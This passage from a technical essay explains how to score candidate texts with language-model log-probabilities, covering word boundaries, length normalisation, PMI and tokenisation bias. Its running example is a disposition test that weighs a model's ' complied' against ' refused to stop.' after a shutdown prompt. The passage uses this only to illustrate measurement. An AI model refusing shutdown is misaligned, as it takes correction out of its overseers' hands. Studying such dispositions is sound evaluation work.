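*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) objects that no fixed list can be right everywhere. A comma ends a word in "end, he said" but not in "1,000", and an apostrophe has different roles in "don't" and "cat's". The paper replaces the list with a finite-state transducer, the kind of machine described earlier for merging spellings. One of the transducer's rules separates a comma from the word before it unless a digit comes next.

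They also criticise how both 2024 papers treat the first word of a text. That word usually has no leading space, so "Hale" at the start of a text is mathematically a different unit from "Hale" later on. Pimentel and Meister give a separate formula for first words, with a different divisor. This rarely affects a margin, because candidates that follow the same prompt normally share the divisor.

### Candidates that stop inside a token

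Token scores can also leave out texts that a researcher meant to count. If " match" is a single token, the score for " mat" excludes every text that begins with that token. This is correct if the candidate is the word "mat", but wrong if the candidate is meant to cover any text that begins with those letters.

The example " natural language processin" from Xu and colleagues shows how large this error can be. Any text that begins with " processing" also begins with " processin", so the shorter string must be at least as probable, but its token score is lower by 11 nats, a factor of about 58,000. The error cancels out of the margin when it occurs at the end of a prompt, but not when it occurs at the end of one candidate.

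Trimming candidates to the same number of characters can accidentally produce endings like "processin". In Chinese, a candidate, like a prompt, can end with a complete word and still stop inside a token.

Even a full stop can be part of a longer token, as when Llama 3's tokenizer merges it with the line breaks that follow. Suppose that after " complied" the model gives 27% to the plain full stop and 27% to the merged token. The probability of a full stop is then 54%, but scoring the canonical tokens of " complied." counts only 27%, so the score is 0.7 nats too low. If the refusal rarely ends a paragraph, its score barely changes, and the margin between the two candidates shifts by about 0.7 nats against compliance.

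### What each ending adds to the score

A researcher can end a candidate in several ways, and each one measures the probability of a different event. In the running example, the bare words " complied" and " refused" score −4.2 and −3.4, a margin of −0.8.

Adding a full stop to both words makes each score include the probability that the sentence ends there. This is 27% for " complied" but might be 8% for " refused", since the model usually continues with " to". The scores become −5.5 and −5.9, and the margin changes to 0.4. Both margins are correct, but they measure different things, and the change is a poor reason to call the model compliant. The score for " refused" fell further because the sentence usually needs more words after it. Closing punctuation works better when both candidates are complete sentences, as in " complied." and " refused to stop."

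Appending an end-of-text token to the candidate adds a term for the probability that nothing follows it. For a chat model, the marker that closes a reply has the same effect and suits short answers. For a base model in the middle of a story, the added term depends heavily on how often documents stop after such a sentence, which has little to do with the disposition being measured.

*On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues, 2024) recommends converting the model to one over characters, using the beam summing method described earlier. A researcher can then compute the probability of any stretch of text, whether or not it matches the tokens. This corrects the score for " processin", but it makes the problem with " mat" worse, because the probability of those characters now includes "match" and "matter" as well as "matron".

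A character-level score for a word must therefore still include where the word ends. Pimentel and Meister suggest adding up the probabilities of the word followed by each character that could end it. Kiegeland and colleagues show why the ending matters with a language that has only two words, "a" and "ab", each with a probability of one half. If a marker appears only at the start of each word, the marked text for "a" is also the beginning of the marked text for "ab", so "a" gets a probability of 1. Putting the marker at the end instead gives "a" its correct probability of one half. English has many such pairs, including "the" and "there", and "in" and "into".

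| Ending | What the score measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None, scored in tokens | The candidate's tokens, whatever follows | Counts "matron" under "mat" |
| Word-ending probability | The complete word, whatever follows | Depends on which tokens count as endings |
| Full stop | The word at the end of a sentence | Favours words that can finish a sentence; the full stop may be part of a longer token |
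| End-of-text token | The candidate as the end of the whole text | Depends on where texts usually stop |
| None, scored in characters | Any text that begins with these letters | Counts "match", "matter" and "matron" |
| Word-ending characters | The complete word in any tokenization | Needs more computation |

For one-word candidates, the word-ending probability is usually the best choice, because it excludes longer words without requiring the sentence to stop.

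### What the correction changed in studies of reading

The correction comes from research on reading, where it has had mixed effects. Researchers there use surprisal, a word's score with the sign reversed, to predict how long people take to read the word.

Oh and Schuler tested it on garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. In "When the guests left the room turned quiet", for example, a reader may take "the room" as the object of "left" until "turned" rules this out. The control version has a comma after "left". Oh and Schuler used GPT-2 models to predict the extra reading time for 24 such sentences, which 2,000 people had read.

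The correction lowered the predicted effect on the two words after "turned", and the drop was significant in all but one comparison. GPT-2 gives a comma after "room" a high probability, so a space there is improbable. The correction moves the surprisal of that space from "turned", where the usual method counts it, to "room". The models had already predicted much less difficulty than people experience, and the correction widened the gap. This result depends on treating a comma as part of the word before it. If punctuation counted as a word ending, a word ending after "room" would be almost certain, and most of the surprisal would stay with "turned".

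The two 2024 papers disagree about whether the correction helps surprisal predict ordinary reading times. Oh and Schuler found that it made surprisal a worse predictor in two collections, Natural Stories and Dundee. Pimentel and Meister found small improvements in the same two collections and in two others, Brown and Provo. For GPT-2 Small, their measure of predictive power rose from 3.47 to 3.63 on Provo but only from 1.06 to 1.07 on Dundee. Few of the gains were significant for individual models, but the gains across all the models together were significant in every collection.

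Oh and Schuler suspect that the statistical methods explain the disagreement. They modelled individual readers' times, while Pimentel and Meister averaged the times for each word, and the two papers controlled for different factors. Oh and Schuler also included partly trained models, while Pimentel and Meister used only fully trained ones. In Oh and Schuler's results, the fit worsened most for models that had seen about 256 to 1,000 batches of training data. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

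Giulianelli and colleagues reject the idea that a word's probability must include the space after it. A reader who sees one word at a time knows that a space comes before the word as well as after it, and eye-tracking studies traditionally group a word with the space before it. They consider which space to include an empirical question. Kiegeland and colleagues later compared the two conventions on eye-tracking data from 46 readers. Surprisal helped predict total reading time under both, but it helped predict the length of the first look at a word only when the space after the word was counted as part of it.

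This dispute is about which word should get the space, and it doesn't justify counting "matron" as "mat". Kiegeland and colleagues treat the two issues separately and require an end marker under either convention.

### Use since 2025

Researchers who study language processing still use the correction. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) applies it to predictions of brain activity. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compares words with non-words using minicons, a software library that, according to the paper, fixes the problem. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to metaphors with GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

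The same idea works for generating words. In *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025) sample a word token by token, stopping with a probability equal to the total probability of all tokens that begin with a space. Kiegeland and colleagues note that Clark, Oh and Schuler had to discard some material because the method doesn't handle punctuation properly.

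*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) notes a small practical drawback of the correction. GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens, and the correction leaves room for only 1,023 tokens of context because the model must also read the word itself to predict what follows.

Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, count a sequence of tokens as a word only if the next token starts with a space or the text ends. They count " go" and "od" as "good" if " movie" comes next, but not if "ness" does. However, their rule misses "good" before a full stop.

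*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that adding word boundaries fundamentally changes how researchers compute surprisal, because it builds in an assumption about which units readers predict. This objection is weaker when a researcher is studying the model itself and has already chosen whole words as candidates. The Evaluation Harness adds up only the candidate's own tokens, so its scores for bare words don't include the word-boundary correction.

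## Candidates with different numbers of tokens

Extra tokens can only lower a candidate's score, so short candidates tend to score higher than long ones. Researchers correct for this in several ways, which can rank the same two candidates in opposite orders.

### Longer texts and longer token sequences

Part of the disadvantage comes from the text itself. " refused to stop at midnight" can't be more probable than " refused to stop", because every text that begins with the longer phrase also begins with the shorter one. In the random-cut experiment with OLMo 2 1B, each character of ordinary English lowered the log probability by about 0.59 nats on average, even with clean cuts. At that rate, a candidate with 14 more characters than another would score about 8 nats lower. A model that read single letters would show the same effect. The lower score is accurate, since the model is less likely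 to write the longer text.

Different tokenizers can split the same text into few tokens or many, but having more tokens doesn't automatically make a text less probable. In the token healing example, " complied" had a probability of 1.50%, and all words beginning with " comp" had a combined probability of 2.95%. Suppose another tokenizer always splits the word into " comp" and "lied", and a model trained with it gives every text the same probability as before. The token " comp" then gets 2.95%, a score of −3.5, and "lied" gets 1.50 ÷ 2.95, or about 51%, a score of −0.7. The sum is −4.2, the same as the single token's score. The sum has an extra term, but its first term is higher than the single token's score because " comp" covers several words.

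An ideal model's summed scores would not depend on the number of tokens. Real models' scores do, partly because a text becomes more probable when it has its own token. But the sum would favour short candidates even if the tokenizer had no effect.

### Four scoring rules

Leo Gao's early analysis for EleutherAI describes four ways to score a candidate. In the formulas below, x is the prompt and y is the candidate.

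| Rule | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | log P(y \| x) | How likely is the model to write this text next? |
| Mean per token | log P(y \| x) ÷ tokens in y | How well does the model predict each token of the text, on average? |
| Mean per character or byte | log P(y \| x) ÷ characters or bytes in y | How well does the model predict each unit of the text, on average? |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log P(y \| x) − log P(y \| neutral prompt) | How much does the question raise the probability of the text? |

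The neutral prompt in the last row leaves out the question. PMI needs an extra run of the model for this prompt, while the other three rules use the same log-probabilities.

Only the sum of the token log-probabilities is the log-probability of a text the model might write. Raising e to the power of the mean log-probability per token gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which *LUMOS* (2026) uses to measure how strongly a model favours an answer. The difference between two such means doesn't measure how many times as probable one text is as the other. PMI isn't a log-probability either, and Qian and colleagues note that converting it into a probability can give a value above 1.

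Suppose candidate A has 2 tokens, 10 characters and a score of −6, while B has 4 tokens, 24 characters and a score of −9:

| Rule | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −6 | −9 | A |
| Mean per token | −3.00 | −2.25 | B |
| Mean per character | −0.60 | −0.375 | B |
| Mean per token, if another tokenizer gives B 2 tokens | −3.00 | −4.50 | A |

A is about 20 times as probable as B by the sum, but the mean per token and the mean per character both favour B. In the last row, B has the same text and total score but fewer tokens, which is enough to make the mean per token favour A. The sum and the mean per character don't change.

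Gao objects to the per-token mean because two models could assign the same probability to every text and still get different per-token means if their tokenizers differ. The Evaluation Harness therefore omits the per-token mean. It reports accuracy using the sum as "acc" and accuracy using the mean per byte as "acc_norm". OpenAI had used the per-token mean for most of its GPT-3 tests but PMI for ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE. According to Gao, the only reason OpenAI gave for the exception was that PMI improved the results.

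Averaging over characters or bytes gives almost the same result for plain English. But a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an emoji four, so the choice matters if only one candidate contains them. The count should also come from the original text, because some tokenizers change or delete characters. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) trained models with 46 tokenizers, three of which had no token for 32 of the 256 possible bytes and silently deleted those bytes. A model using one of these three had an average loss of 0.371 bits per byte on computer code, compared with 0.399 after the missing bytes were restored and the model retrained. The first loss was lower partly because the model never had to predict the deleted bytes.

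### What averaging rewards

Adding predictable words to a candidate raises its mean score per token, even though the longer text is less probable. In the running example, " refused" scores −3.4. The word " to" is very likely to follow and scores −0.3, so " refused to" has a lower sum, −3.7, but a higher mean, −1.85.

Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, rejects the per-token mean because it replaces a bias towards short options with a bias towards predictable ones. *LBR* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that recommend products by scoring their titles. Once a model has the first few words of a title, the rest may be almost certain, but averaging counts every token as equally informative. A compromise is to divide the sum by the number of tokens raised to a power between 0, which gives the sum, and 1, which gives the mean. *LBR* reports that recommendations were often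 best with a power close to 0, which left much of the length bias in place.

Ranking by the mean also depends on where the prompt ends, even when every cut is clean. Suppose a researcher moves the last ten tokens of the prompt into both candidates, and these tokens score −1 in total. A then has 12 tokens and a score of −7, while B has 14 tokens and a score of −10. A still leads by 3 nats on the sum, because the shared tokens add the same amount to both scores. But the means per token are −0.58 for A and −0.71 for B, so A has moved ahead on the mean as well. If the shared tokens had been less predictable and scored −20, B would have stayed ahead on the mean, at −2.07 to A's −2.17.

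### Subtracting the score without the question

PMI compares the scores of the same tokens after two prompts, so a penalty for length or for an awkward split cancels out if it is equally large after both. Suppose A scores −8 after the neutral prompt and B scores −10. Their PMI values are then −6 + 8 = 2 and −9 + 10 = 1, so A ranks higher. If B instead scored −13 after the neutral prompt, its PMI would be 4 and it would rank higher than A.

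The choice of neutral prompt therefore matters, and researchers don't agree on one. Qian and colleagues use an empty prompt, while *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses just "Answer:". Huynh keeps the list of options and removes everything specific to the question. An earlier version of Huynh's study also left out the list. Huynh later considered this a mistake, because a model's general preference among options depends on whether the prompt includes a list and how long the list is.

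When used to study a disposition, PMI can subtract the disposition itself. If further training raises the log probability of " refused to stop." by 2 nats after both the shutdown prompt and the neutral one, the margin between compliance and refusal shifts by 2 nats under the sum but stays the same under PMI. PMI can show whether a particular situation makes refusal more likely, but it can miss a general rise in refusal.

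### Scoring only the first token

Researchers can avoid unequal lengths by comparing only the first token of each candidate. This works for answer letters, where the first token is the whole answer, but it often fails for longer texts.

Comparing only the first tokens fails completely when the candidates share that token. " did stop." and " did not stop." have opposite meanings, but both start with " did", so the margin is exactly zero. The researcher can instead score every token from the first one that differs to the end. This gives the same margin as summing over the full candidates, since the shared tokens add the same amount to both sums.

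Comparing first tokens can also mislead when they differ, because a token's probability includes everything that might follow it. In the running example, " refused" has a probability of 3.3%, but the full candidate " refused to stop." has only 0.055%, less than 2% of that. Much of the rest could belong to texts unrelated to shutdown, such as " refused to answer questions". By contrast, " complied." has 27% of the probability of " complied". This is why refusal is more likely than compliance when only the first tokens are compared, but less likely when the full candidates are.

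The tokenizer also affects first-token scores. In the earlier example, the token " comp" had a probability of 0.55%, and about 37% of that probability went to " complained". Scoring only the first token would therefore give " complained" 0.55%. If the tokenizer had a single token for the word, the score would be about 0.20%, even if the model's probabilities for whole words were the same.

*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models can tell how many bits their own weights use, avoids first-token scores for another reason. These scores often don't match what a model writes. If an assistant opens its reply with "Sure" or "Well", for example, the first-token probabilities of two prepared answers are of little use in predicting how the reply continues.

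### Several wordings of the same answer

A correct score for a text can still understate how probable its meaning is. Suppose a model can express compliance in five ways, such as " complied" and " obeyed", each with a probability of 1%, while it nearly always expresses refusal as " refused", with a probability of 3%. A researcher who compares " complied" with " refused" finds refusal three times as probable, a margin of −1.1 nats. But the five compliant wordings have a combined probability of 5%, so compliance is about 1.7 times as probable as refusal, a margin of 0.5 nats.

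Holtzman and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2021 and called it surface form competition. Tokenization doesn't cause it, because a model that worked with single letters would also divide its probability among synonyms. Tokenization creates a different competition, between token sequences that spell the same text. Adding up the probabilities of all the tokenizations of " complied" would give the total probability of that word, but would not include any of the probability of " obeyed".

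To count several wordings together, a researcher has to add their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The wordings also mustn't overlap. If the list contains both " complied" and " complied with the request", the probability of the first already includes that of the second, so adding both would count some texts twice.

PMI is a more common response to the problem. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) follows Holtzman and colleagues in using it to correct for competition between wordings. PMI helps a wording that is rare everywhere, since its score after the neutral prompt is low too, but it doesn't add the probability of wordings the researcher left out. Listing the candidates in the prompt may also help, because it shows the model which wordings to choose from. The test then measures how the model chooses among the listed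 candidates, not what it would write without the list.

### Which rule works best

Researchers often choose a rule separately for each test. *Dual-objective Language Models* uses the mean per character for five tests (including HellaSwag and PIQA), PMI for three others, and the plain sum for a grammar test.

Qian and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested the sum, the mean per character and PMI, but not the mean per token, on 26 models with 2 billion parameters each and on three models with 7 to 9 billion. Because nobody knows the correct ranking of models in advance, they judged each test design by whether scores rose steadily during training, stood out clearly from chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. They ranked all the designs on each criterion and averaged the ranks into an overall score from 0 to 1. These are the averages for designs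 that used each rule:

| Rule | 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per character | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sum | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| PMI | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The mean per character came out ahead, but it won only 55% of head-to-head comparisons between designs for the smaller models that differed only in this rule. It was best at showing steady progress, PMI was best at separating scores from chance, and the sum gave the most consistent rankings. PMI won only 18% of its comparisons on showing progress, and its advantage in separating scores from chance disappeared in the larger models, falling from 66% to 17%.

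This is weak evidence for a researcher who studies dispositions, because two of the criteria are based on the expectation that a model should improve at the test during training or end up well above chance. A test of whether a model accepts shutdown has no expected direction of change or expected score.

The same study's reversed ranking of six Norwegian models is also weak evidence about length. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 (exact reverse) to 1 (same order), was −0.6. With no ties, this means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. But the two test designs differed in five ways: how they rescaled the scores, how they averaged over tasks, whether the model answered with text or letters, whether they divided by length, and whether they counted correct answers or used the probability of the right one. The design that divided by length also used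 letters as answers, and since all the letters have the same length, dividing by it can't change which one scores highest. The reversal shows that test design matters a great deal, but most of the reversal probably came from the other four differences.

Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, studied small Qwen3 models on five multiple-choice tests. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 51.8% correct when they scored the full text of the answers and 40.7% when they scored the answer letters. The 8-billion-parameter model did better with letters, averaging 82.6% compared with 68.5% for text. Fine-tuning can widen the difference. A 4-billion-parameter model that they trained to answer HellaSwag with letters got 93.9% right that way, but only 68.3% when they scored the text of the endings.

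These results support matching the test to the model's size and training, but they don't show how to correct for length. For their main normalized results, Sood and Savelka used the mean per character on four tests and the mean per token on WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test.

Huynh compared the rules' individual choices in an experiment based on a board game, in which a player gives a clue about two hidden objects by choosing from a fixed menu. For a grapefruit and a faucet, the options include "about the size of a football" and "about the size of a chicken egg". The options differ in length, and in another menu "moves" is one token while "stays still" is three. Huynh scored the same options by PMI, by the sum and by the mean per token, and reports agreement rates of only 58.0% and 63.4% between the rules' choices.

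In the main analysis, Huynh measured how well each chosen clue singled out the hidden pair from 100 possible pairs. The best clue scores 1, and a random choice averages 0.459.

| Model | PMI | Sum | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.670 | 0.654 | 0.655 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.472 | 0.598 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.503 | 0.481 | 0.493 |

Qwen3-8B does clearly better than chance under all three rules, and its base version under none of them. OLMo-2-7B does clearly better than chance under two of the rules, but under PMI it can't be distinguished from random choice. Huynh had chosen PMI as the main rule in advance but recomputed every finding under all three and marked those that held under only one. This is good practice for disposition tests too, because a researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the results could often choose one that supports the conclusion they want.

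Correcting for length can also fix some errors while causing others. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* tested PMI and division by token count on models that answer questions about images. Both corrections helped when the right answer was shorter than the alternatives and hurt when it was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. This pattern is surprising because dividing by length usually helps the longer option. The results are a reason to test a correction on both kinds of question before trusting it.

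### Sentence pairs with unequal token counts

Grammar tests show the effect of token counts more directly because the texts in each pair are so similar. BLiMP, a widely used test, pairs an acceptable English sentence with an unacceptable one that differs only slightly. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher total score. Meister points out that the two sentences can have different numbers of tokens and that the standard test doesn't correct for this.

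Meister's models had the same architecture and, in the main comparison, the same training data, so only their tokenizers differed. Their BLiMP accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 84.1%. All six models with SuperBPE tokenizers, which allow tokens to span several words, scored between 79.2% and 81.1%. Five models with tokenizers built with the UnigramLM method scored between 82.4% and 84.1%. But a tokenizer affects everything a model learns, and Meister didn't measure how much of the difference in accuracy came from unequal token counts.

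Two other studies looked at token counts more closely and reached different conclusions. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) found that the accuracy of ordinary scoring depended on the difference in token count between the two sentences. Asking the model whether a sentence was acceptable and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" was much less sensitive to this difference. As with scoring answer letters, the length of the scored answers doesn't vary with the length of the sentences.

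*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) counted how often each of several models gave the higher probability to the sentence with more tokens in a pair. It found signs of a bias in some models, but no general tendency for sentences with more tokens to get lower probabilities. GPT-2 even seemed to give them higher probabilities. But the pairs came from a search for disagreements between models, so GPT-2's result might reflect biases in the models it was compared with.

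A researcher who writes the candidates can avoid much of the problem by giving them all the same number of tokens. *Anosognosia in LLMs* does this with short answers in the same format, such as "16-bit", and compares their summed log-probabilities. When the token counts are equal, the sum and the mean per token always rank the candidates in the same order. But candidates with equal counts under one tokenizer may not have equal counts under another, so the researcher has to check them again for every model family.

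Sometimes the number of tokens varies with the trait under study. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared texts in standard American English with versions in five other varieties of English. The Appalachian, African American and Chicano versions usually took more tokens than the standard texts, while the Indian and Singaporean versions took fewer, and this order was the same for every family of tokenizers. If two versions had the same total score, the one with more tokens would have the better mean score per token. A researcher could then report a preference for Appalachian English over Indian English that came entirely from dividing by the token count.

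## Text that has a token of its own

In the invented example, " complied" is a single token, while the tokenizer splits " complained" into " comp" and "lained". A real model would probably give " complained" a higher score if it were a single token too. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having its own token makes a text about 3 to 18 times as probable, with the larger figure from its smallest models.

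They call the effect tokenisation bias. Phan and colleagues use almost the same name for the partial token problem, which occurs when someone using a model mistakenly cuts a prompt in the middle of a token. A researcher can repair that mistake. The effect in this section comes from training and occurs even when every cut falls on a token boundary.

### Two comparisons that don't work

Single-token words tend to be more common than words that the tokenizer splits, because tokenizers give tokens to frequent text. Comparing a model's average scores for the two groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. For example, "hello" is usually one token and "appoggiatura" (a musical ornament) is several, but even a model that read single letters would give "hello" the higher average score.

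Another idea is to score the same word twice, once as "hello" and once as "he" followed by "llo". This fails because the training data contained only the first version. The model gives "llo" a low probability after "he" for the same reason that it gives "g" a low probability after the tokens " process" and "in". We want to know what the model would have learned if every "hello" in its training data had been split into "he" and "llo".

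A researcher could answer that by training two models whose vocabularies differ by one token. Lesci and colleagues reject this as too expensive. They add that it would measure the average effect for a family of models, while they want the effect in one particular model.

### Words on either side of a cutoff

Their solution uses the way a tokenizer builds its vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens one by one and would add more if it kept running past the chosen vocabulary size, so the possible tokens form a ranking with an arbitrary cutoff. With a cutoff of 32,000, the candidate ranked 31,990 gets into the vocabulary and the one ranked 32,010 doesn't, although the two are about equally common. If scores drop suddenly at the cutoff, the likely cause is that the strings below it have no token of their own.

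This method, called regression discontinuity, dates from a 1960 paper on educational research. It is like measuring the effect of a scholarship by comparing students who barely passed the exam for it with students who barely failed.

Lesci and colleagues built a tokenizer with 320,000 tokens, cut its list at about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000, and trained models from scratch with the shortened vocabularies. (They couldn't use existing models, because developers rarely publish which tokens would have come next.) They then took a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff and averaged the model's log-probability for each string over the places where it appeared in 10,000 held-out documents. Finally, they fitted this equation:

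average score = a + b × rank + ψ × (1 if the string has its own token, 0 if not)

The first two terms describe the gradual change in scores as strings get rarer. The last term, ψ (psi), is the jump at the cutoff.

The crucial assumption is continuity, meaning that without the difference in tokens, average scores would change smoothly across the cutoff. This is plausible because nobody chose the cutoff by looking at the scores. The estimate also assumes that a straight line fits well within the window, though curved fits gave similar results. Estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 strings on each side.

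Giving "hello" its own token also changes the training data for "he", which no longer appears as a separate token inside that word. Lesci and colleagues therefore left out strings that were part of a longer token in the vocabulary.

### No effect in a perfect model, a huge one at the start

For a single string v, the effect is the difference between two averages:

ψ(v) = average score of v if the model trains with a token for v − average score of v if it trains without one

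Only one of the two exists for any real model, which is why the method estimates an average over many strings.

Lesci and colleagues prove two theorems about this effect. The first is that it is zero in a perfect model. A tokenizer turns each text into exactly one token sequence, so a perfect model gives that sequence the true probability of the text. The probability that "hello" comes next is a ratio of two prefix probabilities, and neither depends on the tokenizer.

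The second theorem concerns an untrained model that gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, 1/V. A string with its own token has a probability of about 1/V, while a string of two tokens has a probability of 1/V². Their scores therefore differ by about log V, and the difference is larger for a string of three or more tokens. For a vocabulary of 32,000, log V is about 10.4 nats.

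Training should move a model from the second case towards the first, so one might expect the effect to shrink steadily to zero.

### What they measured

The main model had 57 million parameters and a BPE vocabulary of 32,000. At the cutoff, strings with their own token scored −7.72 on average, compared with −10.60 for strings without one. The effect is this difference of 2.88 nats, a factor of nearly 18 (the paper gives 17).

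The effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps, then slowly grew until training ended at step 50,000. The growth is surprising because the model was getting better at predicting text during this time, and Lesci and colleagues don't have a tested explanation for it.

Changing the tokenizer made little difference. The effect reached 2.51 nats with WordPiece, another common method that also adds tokens one at a time but picks the pair that occurs together most often relative to how common its parts are. Vocabulary size mattered more, as the effect was weaker with 8,000 tokens and about the same with 32,000 and 128,000. One possible reason is that strings near the 8,000 cutoff are more common, so the model gets more training in predicting them from their pieces.

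The effect was smaller in larger models. It was around 1 nat, a factor of about 2.7 in probability, with 850 million parameters, but it was nearly the same with 340 million. It also didn't shrink during training in the largest models. It could level off at about 1 nat or keep falling in much larger models. The largest model here is about a tenth the size of Llama-3.1-8B, and at the stated settings, 50,000 steps come to only about 13 billion tokens of mostly repeated English text, so I would not treat 1 nat as a constant for current models.

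### A whole word against a split one

In the example, " complied" scores −4.2 and " complained" scores −5.2 − 1.0 = −6.2, a margin of 2.0. Suppose the model is one in which a token of its own would raise the score of " complained" by the average amount:

| Assumed effect | Score of " complained" with its own token | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 nat | −5.2 | 1.0 |
| 2.88 nats | −3.3 | −0.9 |

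With an effect of 1 nat, complying is still more probable, but by a factor of 2.7 instead of 7.4. The smallest model's effect is large enough to make complying the less probable option.

But a researcher can't just add 1 nat to every split word, because the estimate is an average over thousands of strings and all the contexts in which they appear. The effect for " complained" after this prompt could be much larger or smaller. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't solve the problem either. It would give " complained" a score of −3.1 and put it ahead of " complied", a bigger correction than the 1-nat estimate supports. Adding the probabilities of other tokenizations of " complained" also wouldn't solve it, since the model would still have trained without a token for the word.

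Subtracting the score after a neutral prompt removes the penalty only if the penalty is equally large after both prompts. It may not be, since Lesci and colleagues found that scores for strings without their own token vary far more between contexts than scores for strings that have one. It is safer to choose candidates that are both single tokens, or to test several pairs, some with the preferred word split and others with the dispreferred word split.

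### Very common and very rare words

Many words in a disposition test, such as " stop", are far more common than anything near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues think their estimate may also hold outside the window, because average scores hardly changed with rank inside it. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, give a reason to be cautious about this.

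Chung and Kim trained the same model with vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens and compared the loss per word, which is the word's score with the sign reversed. If the tokenizer split a word, they added up the losses of its pieces.

| Model and training text | Loss on the 2,500 most common words, smallest → largest vocabulary | Loss on the 20,000 rarest words, smallest → largest vocabulary |
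|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, about 7.5 billion tokens | Fell by about 0.1 | 11.18 → 13.40 |
| 85 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | 3.85 → 3.74 | 10.20 → 11.79 |
| 450 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 3.77 → 3.68 | 9.69 → 12.76 |

Rare words became less probable, by 1.6 to 3.1 nats, when the vocabulary was larger. Lesci and colleagues' result might lead us to expect the opposite, because a larger vocabulary gives more words their own token. Chung and Kim attribute the drop to a lack of data. A token that appears only a few times in training gives the model little to learn from, while the pieces of a split word also appear in other words.

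The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Lesci and colleagues compared strings within one model, while Chung and Kim changed the whole vocabulary at once, and their average for rare words may include many that stayed split. But having its own token may well put a sufficiently rare word at a disadvantage. For common words, Chung and Kim's experiment can't show whether a single token helps, because over 95% of the 2,500 most common words were already single tokens in the smallest vocabulary. Neither study shows what would happen to " stop" if a tokenizer split it.

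### Pronouns that tokenizers split

Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, came closer to directly testing what happens when a word's tokens are changed and the model is trained again. They studied neopronouns, which some people use instead of "he" or "she". Their tokenizer keeps "him" and "her" whole but splits "xem" into "x" and "em", and "xir" into "x" and "ir".

Their test gives a person's pronouns and then a sentence with a gap, such as "Upon recognizing Casey, the fan asked ___ for an autograph." The model's answer is the pronoun with the highest probability among those with the right grammatical form. Four Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters were correct 73–97% of the time for "he" and 56–76% for "she", but less than 1% of the time for "xe".

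That gap alone doesn't show that splitting matters, since neopronouns are also very rare in the training data. Ovalle and colleagues therefore gave the forms of "xe" their own tokens and trained the smallest model further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had changed 10% of the pronouns to "xe" forms. For comparison, they did the same training with the original tokens. They also tried training only the token embeddings. These are the shares of correct answers for "xe":

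| Further training | Original tokens | Own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | – |
| Whole model | 14.5% | 37.8% |
| Embeddings only | 16.8% | 53.6% |

The models in each row read the same text, so the rarity of the pronouns can't explain the difference between the columns. But part of the difference may arise because the model had already learned "x" and "ir" from other uses, while the new tokens started with random embeddings. The experiment also measures correct choices rather than nats, so its results can confirm the direction of Lesci and colleagues' estimate but not its size.

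The 0.7% results at least partly from a problem with tokens, though a reader could easily mistake it for a model's disposition to ignore people's stated pronouns.

### Masked models err in the other direction

Some language models, such as BERT, fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They don't give the probability of a sentence directly, so researchers instead use pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) examines. To compute it, a program hides each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens.

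Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that scoring words by hiding one token at a time makes split words look far too probable. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When the program hides only "so", the model can easily predict it from "uven" and "ir". The same happens with the other two pieces, so a surprising word gets a high score. On a set of simple sentences in which about 20% of the words were split, sentences with more tokens even tended to get better scores.

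The correction hides the target token together with any later tokens of the same word. The model then has to predict "so" without seeing the rest of "souvenir", much as a left-to-right model would. On the BLiMP grammar test, this raised the accuracy of four models by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. Hiding the entire word every time did not improve accuracy over the original method for any of the four.

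Splitting a word raises its score under the original masked method and, for a different reason, lowers it on average in Lesci and colleagues' left-to-right models. The masked method raises the score because it shows the model part of the answer, and a better scoring program fixes that without retraining.

### Split names in larger models

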